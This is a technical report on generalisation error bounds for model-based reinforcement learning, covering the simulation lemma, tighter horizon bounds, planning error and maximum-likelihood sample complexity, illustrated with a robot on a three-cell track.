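# Generalisation error bounds for model-based reinforcement learning

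## Learned transition models and what a performance bound has to connect

In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent learns from experience to predict how its environment responds to actions, then uses the predictions to decide what to do. The predictions always contain some error. A generalisation error bound is a theorem that puts an upper limit on how much reward the agent can lose because of this error when it acts in the real environment. Such theorems matter most where failed trials are expensive, as in robotics, because they relate performance to something the designer can control beforehand, such as the amount of recorded data.

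### A robot on a track

The standard setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of sets of states and actions, a transition model P that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function r, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a distribution for the starting state. "Markov" means that the distribution of the next state depends only on the current state and action.

For example, suppose a robot moves along a track of three cells, with a charging dock in cell 3. The action "forward" moves it one cell with probability 0.8; with probability 0.2, its wheels slip and it stays put. The action "wait" leaves it where it is. Once the robot reaches the dock, it never leaves. It earns a reward of 1 for every step it spends there and 0 for every step elsewhere.

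A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, such as "always forward". Its return J(π) is the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the powers of γ make later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away has about 35% of the weight of an immediate one. A robot that starts at the dock and earns a reward of 1 at every step has a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. This number, 1/(1−γ), is called the effective horizon. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, it is also the largest possible return.

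The value function V(s) is the return from state s onward. It satisfies a consistency condition, the Bellman equation, which for a policy that takes action a in state s reads

V(s) = r(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′), summed over next states s′.

For "always forward", V(3) = 10. In cell 2 the equation becomes V(2) = 0.9 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × V(2)), so V(2) = 8.78, and the same step gives V(1) = 7.71. A robot that starts in cell 1 therefore has J = 7.71, and no policy does better here. *Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) shows that every such MDP has a policy π* that needs no randomness or memory and is best from all starting states at once.

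Occupancy records where a policy spends its time:

d^π(s, a) = (1−γ) · Σ γᵗ · Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a), summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

Under "always forward" the three cells receive weights of 0.12, 0.11 and 0.77. The return is the average reward under these weights times the effective horizon, 0.771 × 10. Sources differ on whether the occupancy includes the factor (1−γ). *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) and Cevher's EPFL lectures (2025) include it, so the occupancy sums to 1. The lecture notes *Approximate Planning* leave it out, so the weights would sum to 10 in this example. Copying a bound from one convention into the other without adjusting for this makes it wrong by a factor of the effective horizon. In this report, d^π always sums to 1.

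### Collect, fit, plan, act

The robot does not know the figure of 0.8 at the start. A model-based method has it act, stores each transition (s, a, s′), fits a learned model P̂ to the stored transitions, searches for a policy that does well in P̂, and runs that policy on the real track to collect transitions for the next round. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) presents its algorithm as this loop. With few states, the method can estimate each probability by dividing the number of times action a led from s to s′ by the number of times the robot tried a in s. If nine of ten forward commands in each cell moved the robot, P̂ puts the chance at 0.9. In large state spaces, a neural network replaces the table of counts, and training usually looks for the parameters that give the recorded next states the highest probability (maximum likelihood).

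There are many ways to plan with a learned model. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists model predictive control among them, in which the agent replans a short sequence of actions at every step. Dyna-style methods train a policy on transitions sampled from the model. Access to data also varies. An experimenter with a simulator can try any action in any state, an online agent chooses only its policy and learns from the states it reaches by following it, and an offline learner has a fixed dataset whose contents it cannot choose.

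A hat marks anything computed in the learned model, such as the return Ĵ, the value V̂ and the policy π̂ that planning produces. In the robot's model, "always forward" has Ĵ = 7.92, slightly above its true return of 7.71. Planning as if P̂ were exactly right is called certainty equivalence.

Model-free methods update values or policies directly from sampled transitions, without learning an estimate P̂ of the transition probabilities (*Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, 2026). *A Survey on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2022) notes that this gives up flexibility, because a value function is specific to one policy, whereas a learned model can be used to evaluate any policy. This flexibility also creates a problem, since a planner can use P̂ to evaluate policies about which the data contain almost no information.

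### How far P̂ is from P

For each state and action, P and P̂ each give a distribution over next states. For the action "forward" in cell 1, the true probabilities of moving and slipping are p = (0.8, 0.2), and the learned ones are q = (0.9, 0.1). The theorems repeatedly use four measures of the gap between two such distributions.

| Measure | Definition | Value here | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 distance | sum of the absolute differences between p and q | 0.2 | 0 to 2 |
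| Total variation (TV) | half the L1 distance | 0.1 | 0 to 1 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p‖q) | Σ p · log(p/q) | 0.044 | 0 to infinity |
| Squared Hellinger distance, H² | ½ · Σ (√p − √q)² | 0.010 | 0 to 1 |

TV is the measure relevant to returns. If a function of the next state varies by at most R, its expected values under p and q differ by at most R × TV. From cell 1, the robot either stays there or reaches cell 2, and the true values of these cells are 7.71 and 8.78. The model's error of 0.1 therefore shifts the expected value of the next state by 0.1 × 1.07, or about 0.11.

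Unfortunately nobody can compute TV from a dataset. Each visit to a state and action yields one sample from P and never the distribution itself, as Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, note. What the data do give is the log loss, the average of −log P̂(s′ | s, a). On unlimited data from cell 1 the learned model's log loss would be 0.545 and that of the true model 0.500, and the difference is exactly KL(p‖q) = 0.044. Minimising log loss therefore minimises KL, although someone who sees only the 0.545 cannot tell how much of it is unavoidable noise. Pinsker's inequality then leads back to TV:

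TV(p, q) ≤ √(KL(p‖q) / 2).

On the robot's numbers this gives 0.1 ≤ 0.149, so the inequality holds with some slack.

KL is not symmetric (with p and q exchanged it is 0.037), and it is infinite when the model gives zero probability to an outcome that can happen. For example, ten forward commands in a row succeed with probability 11%. Counting would then give q = (1, 0), and KL would be infinite although TV is only 0.2. Hellinger distance stays finite here and still bounds TV, through H² ≤ TV ≤ √2 · H, which makes it a convenient intermediate step in proofs. Its conventions also differ between papers. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) scales the distance to at most 1, as in the table, while *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) omits the factor ½, so H² can be as large as 2.

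### Generalisation error, and why held-out data are not enough

In ordinary supervised learning, a held-out test set is nearly enough to establish how well a classifier will perform. Jiang and Xie recall the standard guarantee that, with probability at least 1−δ, the error rate of a fixed classifier on n fresh examples lies within √(log(2/δ)/(2n)) of its true error rate. With ten thousand examples, the margin is about 1.4 percentage points at 95% confidence. The guarantee assumes that the test examples come from the same distribution as the cases the classifier will face in use.

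A transition model has a generalisation error in this same sense. Let ν be the distribution of states and actions in the data. Then

ε_ν = the average over (s, a) drawn from ν of TV(P(·|s, a), P̂(·|s, a))

is the model's expected error on fresh transitions from the old source. Usage is not uniform. Janner and colleagues take the largest such average over time steps and estimate it from validation loss, whereas Ross and Bagnell reserve the term for the part of the error that more data would remove, and count what even the best model in the class gets wrong as modelling error.

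But once the agent has planned and adopted π̂, the states and actions it meets are determined by π̂ rather than drawn from ν. Ross and Bagnell describe a simulated helicopter whose model is learned from flights close to the desired trajectory. The new controller strays into regions where the model is inaccurate, and it flies the helicopter less well as a result. When Janner and colleagues held a model fixed and kept optimising the policy, the model's error rose as the policy moved away from the one that had gathered the data, though more slowly for models trained on more data.

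The track example shows that ε_ν can be small even when the model leads the planner to a poor choice. Suppose the robot has one more action in cell 1, a jump that lands on the dock with probability 0.3 and otherwise tips the robot off the track, where it earns nothing more. The data-collecting policy jumps in one decision out of a hundred, and the dataset contains a single jump, which happened to land. P̂, estimated by counting, therefore gives jumping a success probability of 1. The TV error for that action is 0.7, but it adds only 0.007 to ε_ν. In the model, jumping has a return of 9 and rolling forward has a return of 7.92, so the planner jumps, although the real return from jumping is 2.7.

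### The chain a full bound needs

A complete theorem has to pass through five quantities, and each step can fail for its own reason.

1. Training loss: the average log loss on the dataset. It stays high however much data arrive if the class of candidate models contains nothing close to P, that is, if realizability fails badly.
2. Error on fresh data from the same source, ε_ν. A flexible model can fit the accidents of a small dataset, as with the one lucky jump.
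3. Error where the new policy goes, the same average taken over d^π̂ instead of ν. The policy may spend its time on states and actions that the data rarely or never contain.
4. Error in predicted return, |J(π) − Ĵ(π)|. Small one-step errors can add up over the effective horizon, because each prediction starts from the state that the last one produced.
5. Performance lost by the chosen policy, J(π*) − J(π̂). Planning favours policies whose return the model overstates.

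The simulation lemma takes care of the step from the third quantity to the fourth. The last step needs only algebra. Add and subtract the model's returns:

J(π*) − J(π̂) = (J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)) + (Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)) + (Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)).

If π̂ is optimal inside the model, the middle bracket is at most zero, so the loss is at most the return error of π* plus the return error of π̂. *Adaptive Memory for Online Reinforcement Learning under Sparse Model Changes* (2026) uses this form. *Approximate Planning* replaces both terms with the worst return error over all policies, which gives a simpler and usually looser bound, and adds a term for imperfect planning. For the jumping robot, the three brackets are −0.21, −1.08 and 6.30, for a loss of 5.01. Nearly all the loss comes from the return error of the policy that the planner picked, and nobody knows which policy that will be when the data are collected.

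Ross and Bagnell join all the links in one inequality. They work with costs; in terms of rewards between 0 and 1, their result says that with high probability, for every comparison policy π′,

J(π′) − J(π̂) ≤ ε_plan + ½ (C_π̂ + C_π′) · γ/(1−γ)² · (ε_class + ε_n).

Here ε_plan is how far π̂ falls short of π′ inside the model. The terms in the last bracket are L1 errors under ν. ε_class is the error of the best model in the class, which is zero under realizability, and ε_n is the error from having only n samples, which typically shrinks like 1/√n. The coverage coefficients C_π̂ and C_π′ are each the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of how often the policy visits a pair to how often the pair appears in the data. For the jumping robot, the ratio is already 10 on the jump, which makes up 10% of the occupancy but 1% of the data.

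Ross and Bagnell construct cases in which their main inequality holds with equality, so no one can improve it in general without further assumptions. The bound can still be too weak to use when γ is close to 1. Suppose coverage is perfect (both coefficients equal 1), planning is exact and the L1 error is 0.01. At γ = 0.9, the horizon factor is 90 and the policy loses at most 0.9 out of a possible 10. At γ = 0.99, the factor is 9,900 and the bound allows a loss of 99 out of a possible 100.

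### Three questions for one model

A model that is good enough for one task may be useless for another. Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, separates estimating the return of a given policy from planning a new one. Estimation only needs Ĵ(π) to be close to J(π) for the given policy, so only the model's errors along that policy's path matter. The robot's model meets this requirement for the "always forward" policy, where the two returns are 7.92 and 7.71.

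Choosing the best policy is harder than evaluating one because the model has to rank many policies correctly, including policies nobody has run. The same model that evaluates rolling forward so well fails here because of the jump. Choosing is also easier in one way, because the values of Ĵ don't have to be accurate if their order is right. If Ĵ exceeded J by exactly 5 for every policy, every evaluation would be wrong, but the policy with the highest Ĵ would still be the best one.

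A bound on return does not establish that a controller keeps a physical system stable. Suppose a deviation x from a target evolves as x′ = a·x + u, where u is the control. An engineer who trusts an estimate â of a sets u = −â·x to remove the deviation in one step, but each step actually multiplies the deviation by a − â. With a = 2 and â = 1.5, the deviation halves at every step even though the estimate is well off. With â = 0.95, it grows by 5% a step and passes a hundred times its starting size after 95 steps. Yet with a cost of x² per step and γ = 0.9, the total discounted cost is finite, about 129 times the first step's cost, because discounting shrinks later costs slightly faster than they grow. TV does not help either, since in a noise-free system it equals 1 for any wrong prediction, however small the error. Theorems on closed-loop stability therefore usually bound how large the error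 in quantities like a can be before feedback fails to stabilise the system.

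## How one-step prediction error becomes error in predicted return

The simulation lemma bounds the difference between the predicted and real return when the model makes a small error at every step. It is usually stated as an inequality, which follows from an exact identity. This section gives the identity first so that readers can see what information is lost in deriving each bound below from it.

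### An exact formula for the gap

Fix a policy π and suppose the agent may also have learned the reward function, with r̂ as its estimate of r. Write PV̂ for the average of V̂ over next states drawn from P(·|s, a), and similarly for P̂V̂ and PV. In a state s where π takes action a, the Bellman equations of the real environment and the model are

V(s) = r + γ · PV and V̂(s) = r̂ + γ · P̂V̂.

Subtracting one from the other gives

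V(s) − V̂(s) = (r − r̂) + γ · (PV − P̂V̂).

The last bracket mixes two discrepancies, since both the transition probabilities and the values differ. Adding and subtracting PV̂ separates them:

V(s) − V̂(s) = (r − r̂) + γ · (P − P̂)V̂ + γ · P(V − V̂).

Call the first two terms together Δ(s, a), the one-step error. The third term is the same gap V − V̂ again, one real step later and discounted once. Substituting the equation into itself therefore produces Δ at the starting state, plus γ times the expected Δ one real step later, plus γ² times the expected Δ two real steps later, and so on. What remains after t substitutions carries a factor of γᵗ and vanishes. The occupancy d^π collects exactly these discounted weights, scaled to sum to 1, so

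J(π) − Ĵ(π) = 1/(1−γ) · average over (s, a) from d^π of [ r − r̂ + γ · (P − P̂)V̂ ].

Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, derive the identity this way for a known reward. Their occupancy weights sum to 1/(1−γ), so the factor in front disappears. The factor reappears in their later inequality, which includes reward error. That inequality is valid, but it is looser than necessary unless the weights are taken to sum to 1. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) extends the lemma to policies that depend on the past by defining values on whole histories instead of single states.

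We can check this with the robot on its track. Its rewards are known, and the model's values for the three cells under "always forward" are 7.92, 8.90 and 10. In cell 1, the model moves 0.1 too much probability from cell 1 to cell 2, so Δ = 0.9 × 0.1 × (7.92 − 8.90) = −0.088. The same calculation gives −0.099 in cell 2, and the model makes no error at the dock. Weighting these errors by the occupancies of 0.122 and 0.107 and multiplying by the effective horizon of 10 gives −0.213, which equals the real return of 7.710 minus the predicted 7.923. For the jump, Δ = 0.9 × (0.3 − 1) × 10 = −6.3. The robot jumps only once, at the start, so the difference in return is also −6.3.

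### Real states, model values

The formula averages over states of the real environment but weights the errors there by the model's value function, because it comes from replacing the model's transitions with real ones, one at a time. Suppose the robot takes k steps on the real track and the model predicts everything after that. With k = 0 the expected return is Ĵ, and as k grows it approaches J. Going from k to k + 1 replaces only the transition out of the state reached after k steps. The robot reached that state by real steps, so the average is over the real occupancy. The model still predicts everything after the replaced transition, so the errors are weighted by V̂. Adding up the changes in expected return over all k gives the identity.

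The order can also be reversed, with the model's steps first and the real environment afterwards. The formula then has the model's occupancy and the real value function. Jamieson's lecture slides on statistical reinforcement learning state this mirror image in matrix form,

Q^π − Q̂^π = γ (I − γP̂^π)⁻¹ (P − P̂) V^π,

where Q^π(s, a) is the return from taking a in s and following π afterwards, and the inverse matrix adds up discounted visits inside the model. Either version is exact, but their parts are not interchangeable. On the robot's track, taking both the occupancy and the values from the real environment gives a gap of 0.235, and taking both from the model gives 0.193. The correct figure is 0.213.

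Which version is more useful depends on what a designer can measure. A designer can estimate the model's occupancy for any policy by simulation, without touching the real system, but doesn't know the real values that go with it. Estimating the real occupancy requires data from running the policy or a similar one, but the designer can compute V̂. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) bounds the gap by the average TV error over the model's occupancy, with a factor of 2γ/(1−γ)², although a factor of γ/(1−γ)² is enough.

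### The classical bound

To get from the identity to a bound, suppose that all rewards, real and learned, lie between 0 and 1. Suppose also that in every state and for every action the reward error is at most ε_r and the TV error at most ε. The model's values lie between 0 and 1/(1−γ). A change of at most ε in the next-state distribution therefore shifts their average by at most ε/(1−γ), and the identity yields

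|J(π) − Ĵ(π)| ≤ ε_r/(1−γ) + γε/(1−γ)².

Most papers now call this inequality the simulation lemma. A sharper version replaces ε with the mean TV error over d^π. The uniform version is weaker, but it holds for all policies at once, so it applies before the planner's policy is known.

Kearns and Singh (2002) named the lemma in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, where they needed it for an exploration algorithm. Their agent has to determine when it has tried the actions in a state often enough for its estimates there to be reliable. The original condition was much stricter than today's. The lemma guaranteed that the returns would agree within η only if every transition probability was accurate to within order (η/(N·T·G))², where N is the number of states, T the horizon and G the largest possible return over T steps.

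Kearns and Singh prove the bound by considering whole paths. They first set aside all transitions with probability below √α. A run of T steps includes one of these with probability at most √α·N·T, so paths containing them contribute little to the return. On the remaining paths, an absolute error of α in a transition probability is a relative error of at most √α, so the probability of a T-step path is off by a factor of at most (1 + √α)ᵀ. Choosing α small enough keeps both sources of error below η.

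The modern version gives a tighter bound for the same accuracy. If each of N probabilities is off by at most α, TV is at most Nα/2, so α of order η/(N·T²) suffices. With rewards up to 1, G can be as large as T, and the 2002 condition then requires α to be roughly (η/(N·T²))². For 100 states, a horizon of 10 and η = 1, the 2002 condition requires an accuracy of about 10⁻⁸ and the modern version about 10⁻⁴, ignoring constants. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) traces the switch from single probabilities to whole distributions back to a 2003 paper by Kakade, Kearns and Langford.

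Many papers work with episodes of H steps and no discounting. The argument is the same, except that the values now shrink as the episode runs out. A wrong transition at step t, counting from 0, can affect only the H − 1 − t rewards still to come. Adding H − 1, H − 2, and so on down to 0 gives

|J(π) − Ĵ(π)| ≤ H·ε_r + H(H−1)/2 · ε.

The last transition adds no error, because no reward follows it. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Frontier*, obtain this bound from a finite-horizon version of the identity. Before simplifying, they weight the TV error at each step by the spread of the model's values at the next step, which can be far smaller than the number of rewards remaining. Swamy, Mao and colleagues (2025), in their lecture notes *Model-Based RL*, prove a bound with the same factor H(H−1)/2 by working backwards from the final step. However, they apply the factor to the L1 distance,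 which they call total variation. Because the L1 distance is twice TV, their bound is twice as large as it needs to be.

### Linear or quadratic in the horizon

Some papers describe the lemma's dependence on the horizon as quadratic and others as linear, but they usually mean the same inequality. With rewards between 0 and 1, the transition term is γε/(1−γ)², so doubling a long effective horizon roughly quadruples it. One factor of 1/(1−γ) counts the steps at which the model can err, and the other measures how much future reward a single wrong transition can affect.

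The second factor is also the largest possible return, V_max. If it stays visible as a symbol, the term becomes

γ/(1−γ) · ε · V_max,

and the dependence looks linear. *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) states the lemma in this form. So does Jiang, who calls linear growth the best one can hope for in general from methods that learn from single transitions. Jiang adds that popular model-free methods often have a quadratic dependence when they choose a policy, with V_max factored out in the same way. A comparison that left V_max visible on one side only would hide this advantage of model-based learning.

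The error in predicted return grows linearly with H if the agent receives just one reward, between 0 and 1, at the end of an episode. The model still has H chances to go wrong, but each mistake can change the predicted return by at most 1. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) treats such a case, in which a simulator predicts the state after H steps and an evaluator scores the result. The simulator contributes at most H·ε to the error in the predicted score.

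### Counting more probability than there is

With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, returns lie between 0 and 100. Even for a model with a TV error of only 0.01 everywhere, the classical bound on the error in predicted return is 99. With a TV error of 0.05, the bound is 495, which is uninformative because the error cannot exceed 100.

Lobel and Parr located the waste in the usual recursive proof. Let E be the largest gap between V and V̂ in any state. One application of the Bellman equations shows that

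E ≤ ε_r + γε/(1−γ) + γE,

and solving for E gives the classical bound. But every round of this recursion charges for a fresh ε of misplaced probability, no matter how much the earlier rounds have already misplaced. Written out for the distribution of states after t steps, the same reasoning allows a TV distance of tε. With ε = 0.01 that comes to 150% after 150 steps, although a distribution has only 100% to misplace.

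Lobel and Parr bound the overlap between the real and predicted state distributions after t steps. The overlap is the sum, over all states, of the smaller of the two probabilities, and it equals 1 minus the TV distance. It starts at 1. From each state where the distributions overlap, the real and learned transitions agree on at least a fraction 1 − ε of the next-state probability, so each step preserves at least that fraction of the overlap. After t steps the overlap is therefore at least (1−ε)ᵗ. For ε = 0.01 and t = 150, this lower bound is 0.22, so the TV distance is at most 0.78.

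The rewards follow from this. On the overlapping part, the expected rewards differ by at most ε_r per unit of probability. On the rest they can differ by at most 1, when the real environment pays the full reward there and the model predicts none. The expected rewards at step t therefore differ by at most 1 − (1−ε_r)(1−ε)ᵗ. Discounting and summing gives the new bound:

|V(s) − V̂(s)| ≤ 1/(1−γ) − (1−ε_r) / (1 − γ(1−ε)).

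(Lobel and Parr write ε_T/2 where this formula has ε, because they measure transition error in L1 distance.)

If the rewards are known exactly, the classical bound is x times the largest possible return, where x = γε/(1−γ). The new bound is x/(1+x) times the largest possible return, so it never exceeds that return.

A cruder fix is to cap the bound on TV distance at 1. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* bounds the TV distance for the state after H steps by the smaller of 1 and H·ε. Applying this cap at every step of a discounted return removes the impossibly large values but still overcounts error before the cap takes effect. The table compares all three bounds for γ = 0.99 and known rewards.

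| TV error ε in every state | Classical bound | Capped at each step | Lobel and Parr |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 62.8 | 49.7 |
| 0.05 | 495 | 90.1 | 83.2 |
| 0.2 | 1,980 | 97.0 | 95.2 |

The new bound is much tighter than the classical one only where the guarantee is poor. To keep the error in predicted return below 10, the classical bound requires a TV error of at most 0.00101, and the new one at most 0.00112. Lobel and Parr note that the two are close because the classical bound is the linear part of theirs when both errors are close to zero. The classical bound is therefore adequate for very accurate models, but it is too loose for moderate errors and long horizons, a common combination in practice.

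The correction also works for undiscounted episodes of H steps, where the bound becomes H − (1−ε_r) · (1 − (1−ε)ᴴ)/ε. For 100 steps, known rewards (ε_r = 0) and a total variation error of ε = 0.01, the bound is 36.6, compared with 49.5 without the correction.

### The example that attains the bound, and what "tight" means

Lobel and Parr use a two-state example to show that no smaller bound can hold under the same assumptions. Suppose the robot stays on the dock forever and earns 1 at every step. The model wrongly predicts that at each step the robot has probability ε of rolling off, after which it never returns and earns nothing. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the real value is 100 and the predicted value is 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99) = 50.3. The gap of 49.7 equals the bound. If the model also understates the reward on the dock by ε_r, the gap equals the full formula.

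The prediction error here acts as a second discount. Discounting by 0.99 is equivalent to a 1% chance at each step that all rewards stop. The prediction error adds another 1% chance, which roughly halves the effective horizon.

The bound is tight for the worst case over all environments and models whose one-step errors stay below ε_r and ε in every state. A typical model with such errors may predict the return more accurately. The example is extreme because every error pushes in the same direction, towards a worthless state with no escape.

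The robot on its ordinary track, with γ = 0.9, shows how much worst-case bounds can overstate the error. The model's largest TV error under "always forward" is 0.1. From that number alone, the classical bound allows an error of 9 in the predicted return, and Lobel and Parr's bound allows 4.7. Averaging the TV error over the real occupancy, which accounts for the model being exact at the dock, lowers the bound to 2.1. Also using the actual spread of the model's values, from 7.92 to 10, instead of the largest possible spread, as Zhu and colleagues do, lowers it to 0.43. The true error is 0.21. The later refinements tighten the bound most because the model confuses neighbouring cells that are worth nearly the same, which is also the reason for measuring model error by its effect on values.

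Averaging over the occupancy does not entirely avoid the worst case. In a reversed version of the dock example, the real robot rolls off with probability 0.01 per step and the model predicts that it stays. The gap is again 49.7. The real robot now spends only 50.3% of its discounted time on the dock, and the model makes no errors elsewhere, so the average TV error is 0.00503. Multiplying this by γ/(1−γ)² = 9,900 gives exactly the gap of 49.7. Dann and colleagues cite Lobel and Parr for the claim that the horizon dependence of their averaged lemma is tight. The reversed example shows that this claim is correct, although Lobel and Parr's theorem is about uniform error and mainly shows that the older uniform bound is loose.

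### Why planning can double the error

So far the policy has been fixed. When the agent instead picks the policy π̂ that is optimal in the model, the three-bracket decomposition from the previous section limits its loss to the evaluation error of π* plus that of π̂. Swamy and colleagues mention the nickname "double simulation lemma" for this argument. Under a uniform bound B on the evaluation error, which holds for every policy, the result is

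J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 2B.

The two errors add up when the model underestimates the return of π* and overestimates that of π̂, and both errors can reach their maximum at once. One example, again with γ = 0.99, has a state with two actions, "work" and "gamble". Working gives a reward of 0.99 per step and gambling gives 0. After either action, the agent stays in the state with probability 0.99 and moves permanently to another state with probability 0.01. Working actually leads to a state with reward 1 per step, and gambling to one with reward 0 per step. The model swaps these two destinations, which gives a TV error of 0.01 for each action.

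Always working has a real return of 99.5, and always gambling has a real return of 0. In the model both policies have the same return, 49.7, so the planner could choose either, and a slightly lower wage would make it choose gambling. Gambling loses 99.5 in real return compared with working, which is twice the evaluation bound of 49.7. The factor of two therefore cannot be removed without further assumptions, even when B is Lobel and Parr's bound.

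Doubling the bound B makes the accuracy requirement stricter. At γ = 0.99, the planning guarantee is informative only if 2B is less than 100. In every state, this requires a TV error below about 0.005 with the classical bound, or below about 0.01 with the tight one. At a TV error of 0.001, the tight bound limits the planned policy's loss to 18 out of 100.

The same reasoning applies to a choice between a few candidates. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* shows that if every predicted score is within η of the truth, the candidate with the highest predicted score has a true score at most 2η below the best. If the best candidate's true score exceeds the second best's by more than 2η, the selection is correct. Zhu and colleagues bound the error of each policy separately, so a new policy is certain to improve on the current one if its predicted advantage exceeds the sum of the two bounds. The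 robot's model predicts that jumping has an advantage of 1.08 over rolling forward, but the error for the jump alone is 6.3, so no valid error bounds could have guaranteed that the switch was an improvement.

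## How accurately a transition model can be learned from a finite sample

The simulation lemma takes the model's one-step error as given. That error depends on the amount of data, the number of models the learner chooses among, and how the data were collected. The basic guarantee applies to models fitted by maximum likelihood.

### Maximum likelihood with a finite list of candidates

Suppose the data are n independent transitions. Each pair (s, a) comes from a fixed distribution ν, and each next state s′ comes from P(·|s, a). The learner has a finite list 𝒫 of candidate models, and realizability holds, so P is on the list. Let P̂ be the candidate with the largest total log probability on the data. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

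average over ν of H²(P, P̂) ≤ log(|𝒫|/δ) / n,

where H² is the squared Hellinger distance and |𝒫| the number of candidates. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) gives the bound with an extra factor of 2, because its definition of the distance leaves out the factor ½.

The proof is short. Maximum likelihood can prefer a rival Q to P only if the product of the ratios Q(s′|s, a)/P(s′|s, a) over the data is at least 1. The square root of the product is then at least 1 too, and by Markov's inequality the probability of this is at most the expected value of the square root. Because the transitions are independent, this expectation is a product of n equal factors. Each factor is the average over ν of Σ √(P·Q), which equals 1 − h², where h² is the average squared Hellinger distance between P and Q. The rival therefore fits at least as well as P with probability at most

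(1 − h²)ⁿ ≤ e^(−n·h²).

For the robot on its track, a model that puts the chance of moving at 0.9 instead of the true 0.8 has h² = 0.010. After 500 forward commands, the chance that it fits the data at least as well as the true model is at most 0.6%. For any model whose h² exceeds log(|𝒫|/δ)/n, this chance is below δ/|𝒫|. Summing over all such models shows that the chance that any of them fits at least as well as the true model is below δ, which proves the bound.

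The square root is also why the theorem uses Hellinger distance instead of KL divergence. The expected square-root ratio stays below 1 even for a candidate with infinite KL divergence, so the proof doesn't need a lower bound on the candidates' probabilities.

A bound on TV follows from the inequality TV ≤ √2 · H. Squaring it gives TV² ≤ 2H², and an average is never larger than the root of the average square, so

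ε_ν ≤ √(2 · log(|𝒫|/δ) / n).

With a million candidate models and 10,000 transitions, the average TV error is at most 0.058 with 95% confidence. Squaring the number of candidates, to 10¹², raises this bound only to 0.078. Suppose the policy visits the same states as the data and γ = 0.9, so that the simulation lemma multiplies the average TV error by 90. With a TV error of 0.058, the predicted return could then be off by as much as 5.2 out of a possible 10. Reducing that return error to 0.1 would take 27 million transitions.

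### Brackets for infinite classes

A class with even one adjustable real parameter contains infinitely many models, so log |𝒫| is infinite. Models that barely differ should not count separately, but a small difference in probability can make a large difference in likelihood. For example, raising the probability of an outcome from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁴ multiplies the likelihood by 100,000 each time the outcome occurs.

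Statisticians deal with this by using brackets. A bracket is a pair of functions l ≤ u, and it contains every model that lies between them everywhere. It is an ε-bracket if the distance between l and u is at most ε in a chosen norm. The bracketing number N(ε) is the smallest number of ε-brackets that cover the class. Since u is an upper limit on the likelihood of every model in its bracket, the proof above can compare P with the finitely many functions u instead of the infinitely many models. Each u sums to slightly more than 1, which adds a term of √ε. *On the Provable Advantage of Unsupervised Pretraining* (2023) takes ε = 1/n², so the extra term is only 1/n, and obtains

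H² ≤ (2/n) · log(N(1/n²)/δ).

In *Model-based RL as a Minimalist Approach to Horizon-Free and Second-Order Bounds*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) use a bracketing number of at most (c/ε)^(S²A) for a table of probabilities with S states and A actions, where c is a constant. The logarithm of this bound is S²A · log(c/ε), where S²A is the number of entries in the table. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, the table has ten million entries. Prior knowledge can make the class much smaller. If the robot's designer knows that the wheels slip equally often in every cell, the class has a single parameter however long the track is.

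### What a simulator makes possible

A generative model is a simulator that returns a sampled next state for any state and action on request. It is the cleanest setting for studying whether an agent needs enough data to estimate all S²A transition probabilities before it can plan well. The designer queries every state-action pair N times, sets P̂ to the observed frequencies and plans in the resulting model. Because the designer can sample every pair, sampling is the only source of error.

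Jamieson, in *Sample Complexity with a Generative Model*, begins with the direct route, which makes P̂ accurate in L1 distance at every pair. The L1 distance is the largest value of Σ z(s′) · (P − P̂)(s′) over all 2^S ways of giving each next state a weight z(s′) of +1 or −1. For fixed weights, Hoeffding's inequality limits the gap between the true mean and the sample mean. Covering all 2^S weightings at once adds a term proportional to S, so the L1 error is roughly √(S/N). The simulation lemma requires an L1 error of about (1−γ)²ε to keep the return error below ε. The total number of samples is therefore about

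S²A / ((1−γ)⁴ε²).

Suppose S = 1,000, A = 10, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, which is 1% of the largest possible return. If we ignore constants and logarithms, as in all the counts below, the L1 error can be at most 10⁻⁴. This takes 10¹¹ samples at each of the 10,000 state-action pairs, or 10¹⁵ in total.

Agarwal, Kakade and Yang (2020), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal*, show that the same procedure finds an ε-optimal policy with only about

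SA / ((1−γ)³ε²)

samples. That is 10¹⁰ in the example, or a million per pair. With a million samples, the L1 error can still be about 0.03, which is 300 times what the direct route tolerates. Lobel and Parr's bound would allow the predicted return to be off by about 61 out of 100 for such a model, and doubling this for planning gives more than 100. Yet the planned policy loses only about 1.

A factor of S disappears because the model's errors affect returns only through the value function. In the exact identity behind the simulation lemma, the transition error appears as (P − P̂)V, the error in the average value of the next state. This term is zero if the model only misallocates probability among equally valuable next states. For a fixed function V, it is the difference between the true mean and the sample mean of a single number, so its size doesn't depend on the number of possible next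 states.

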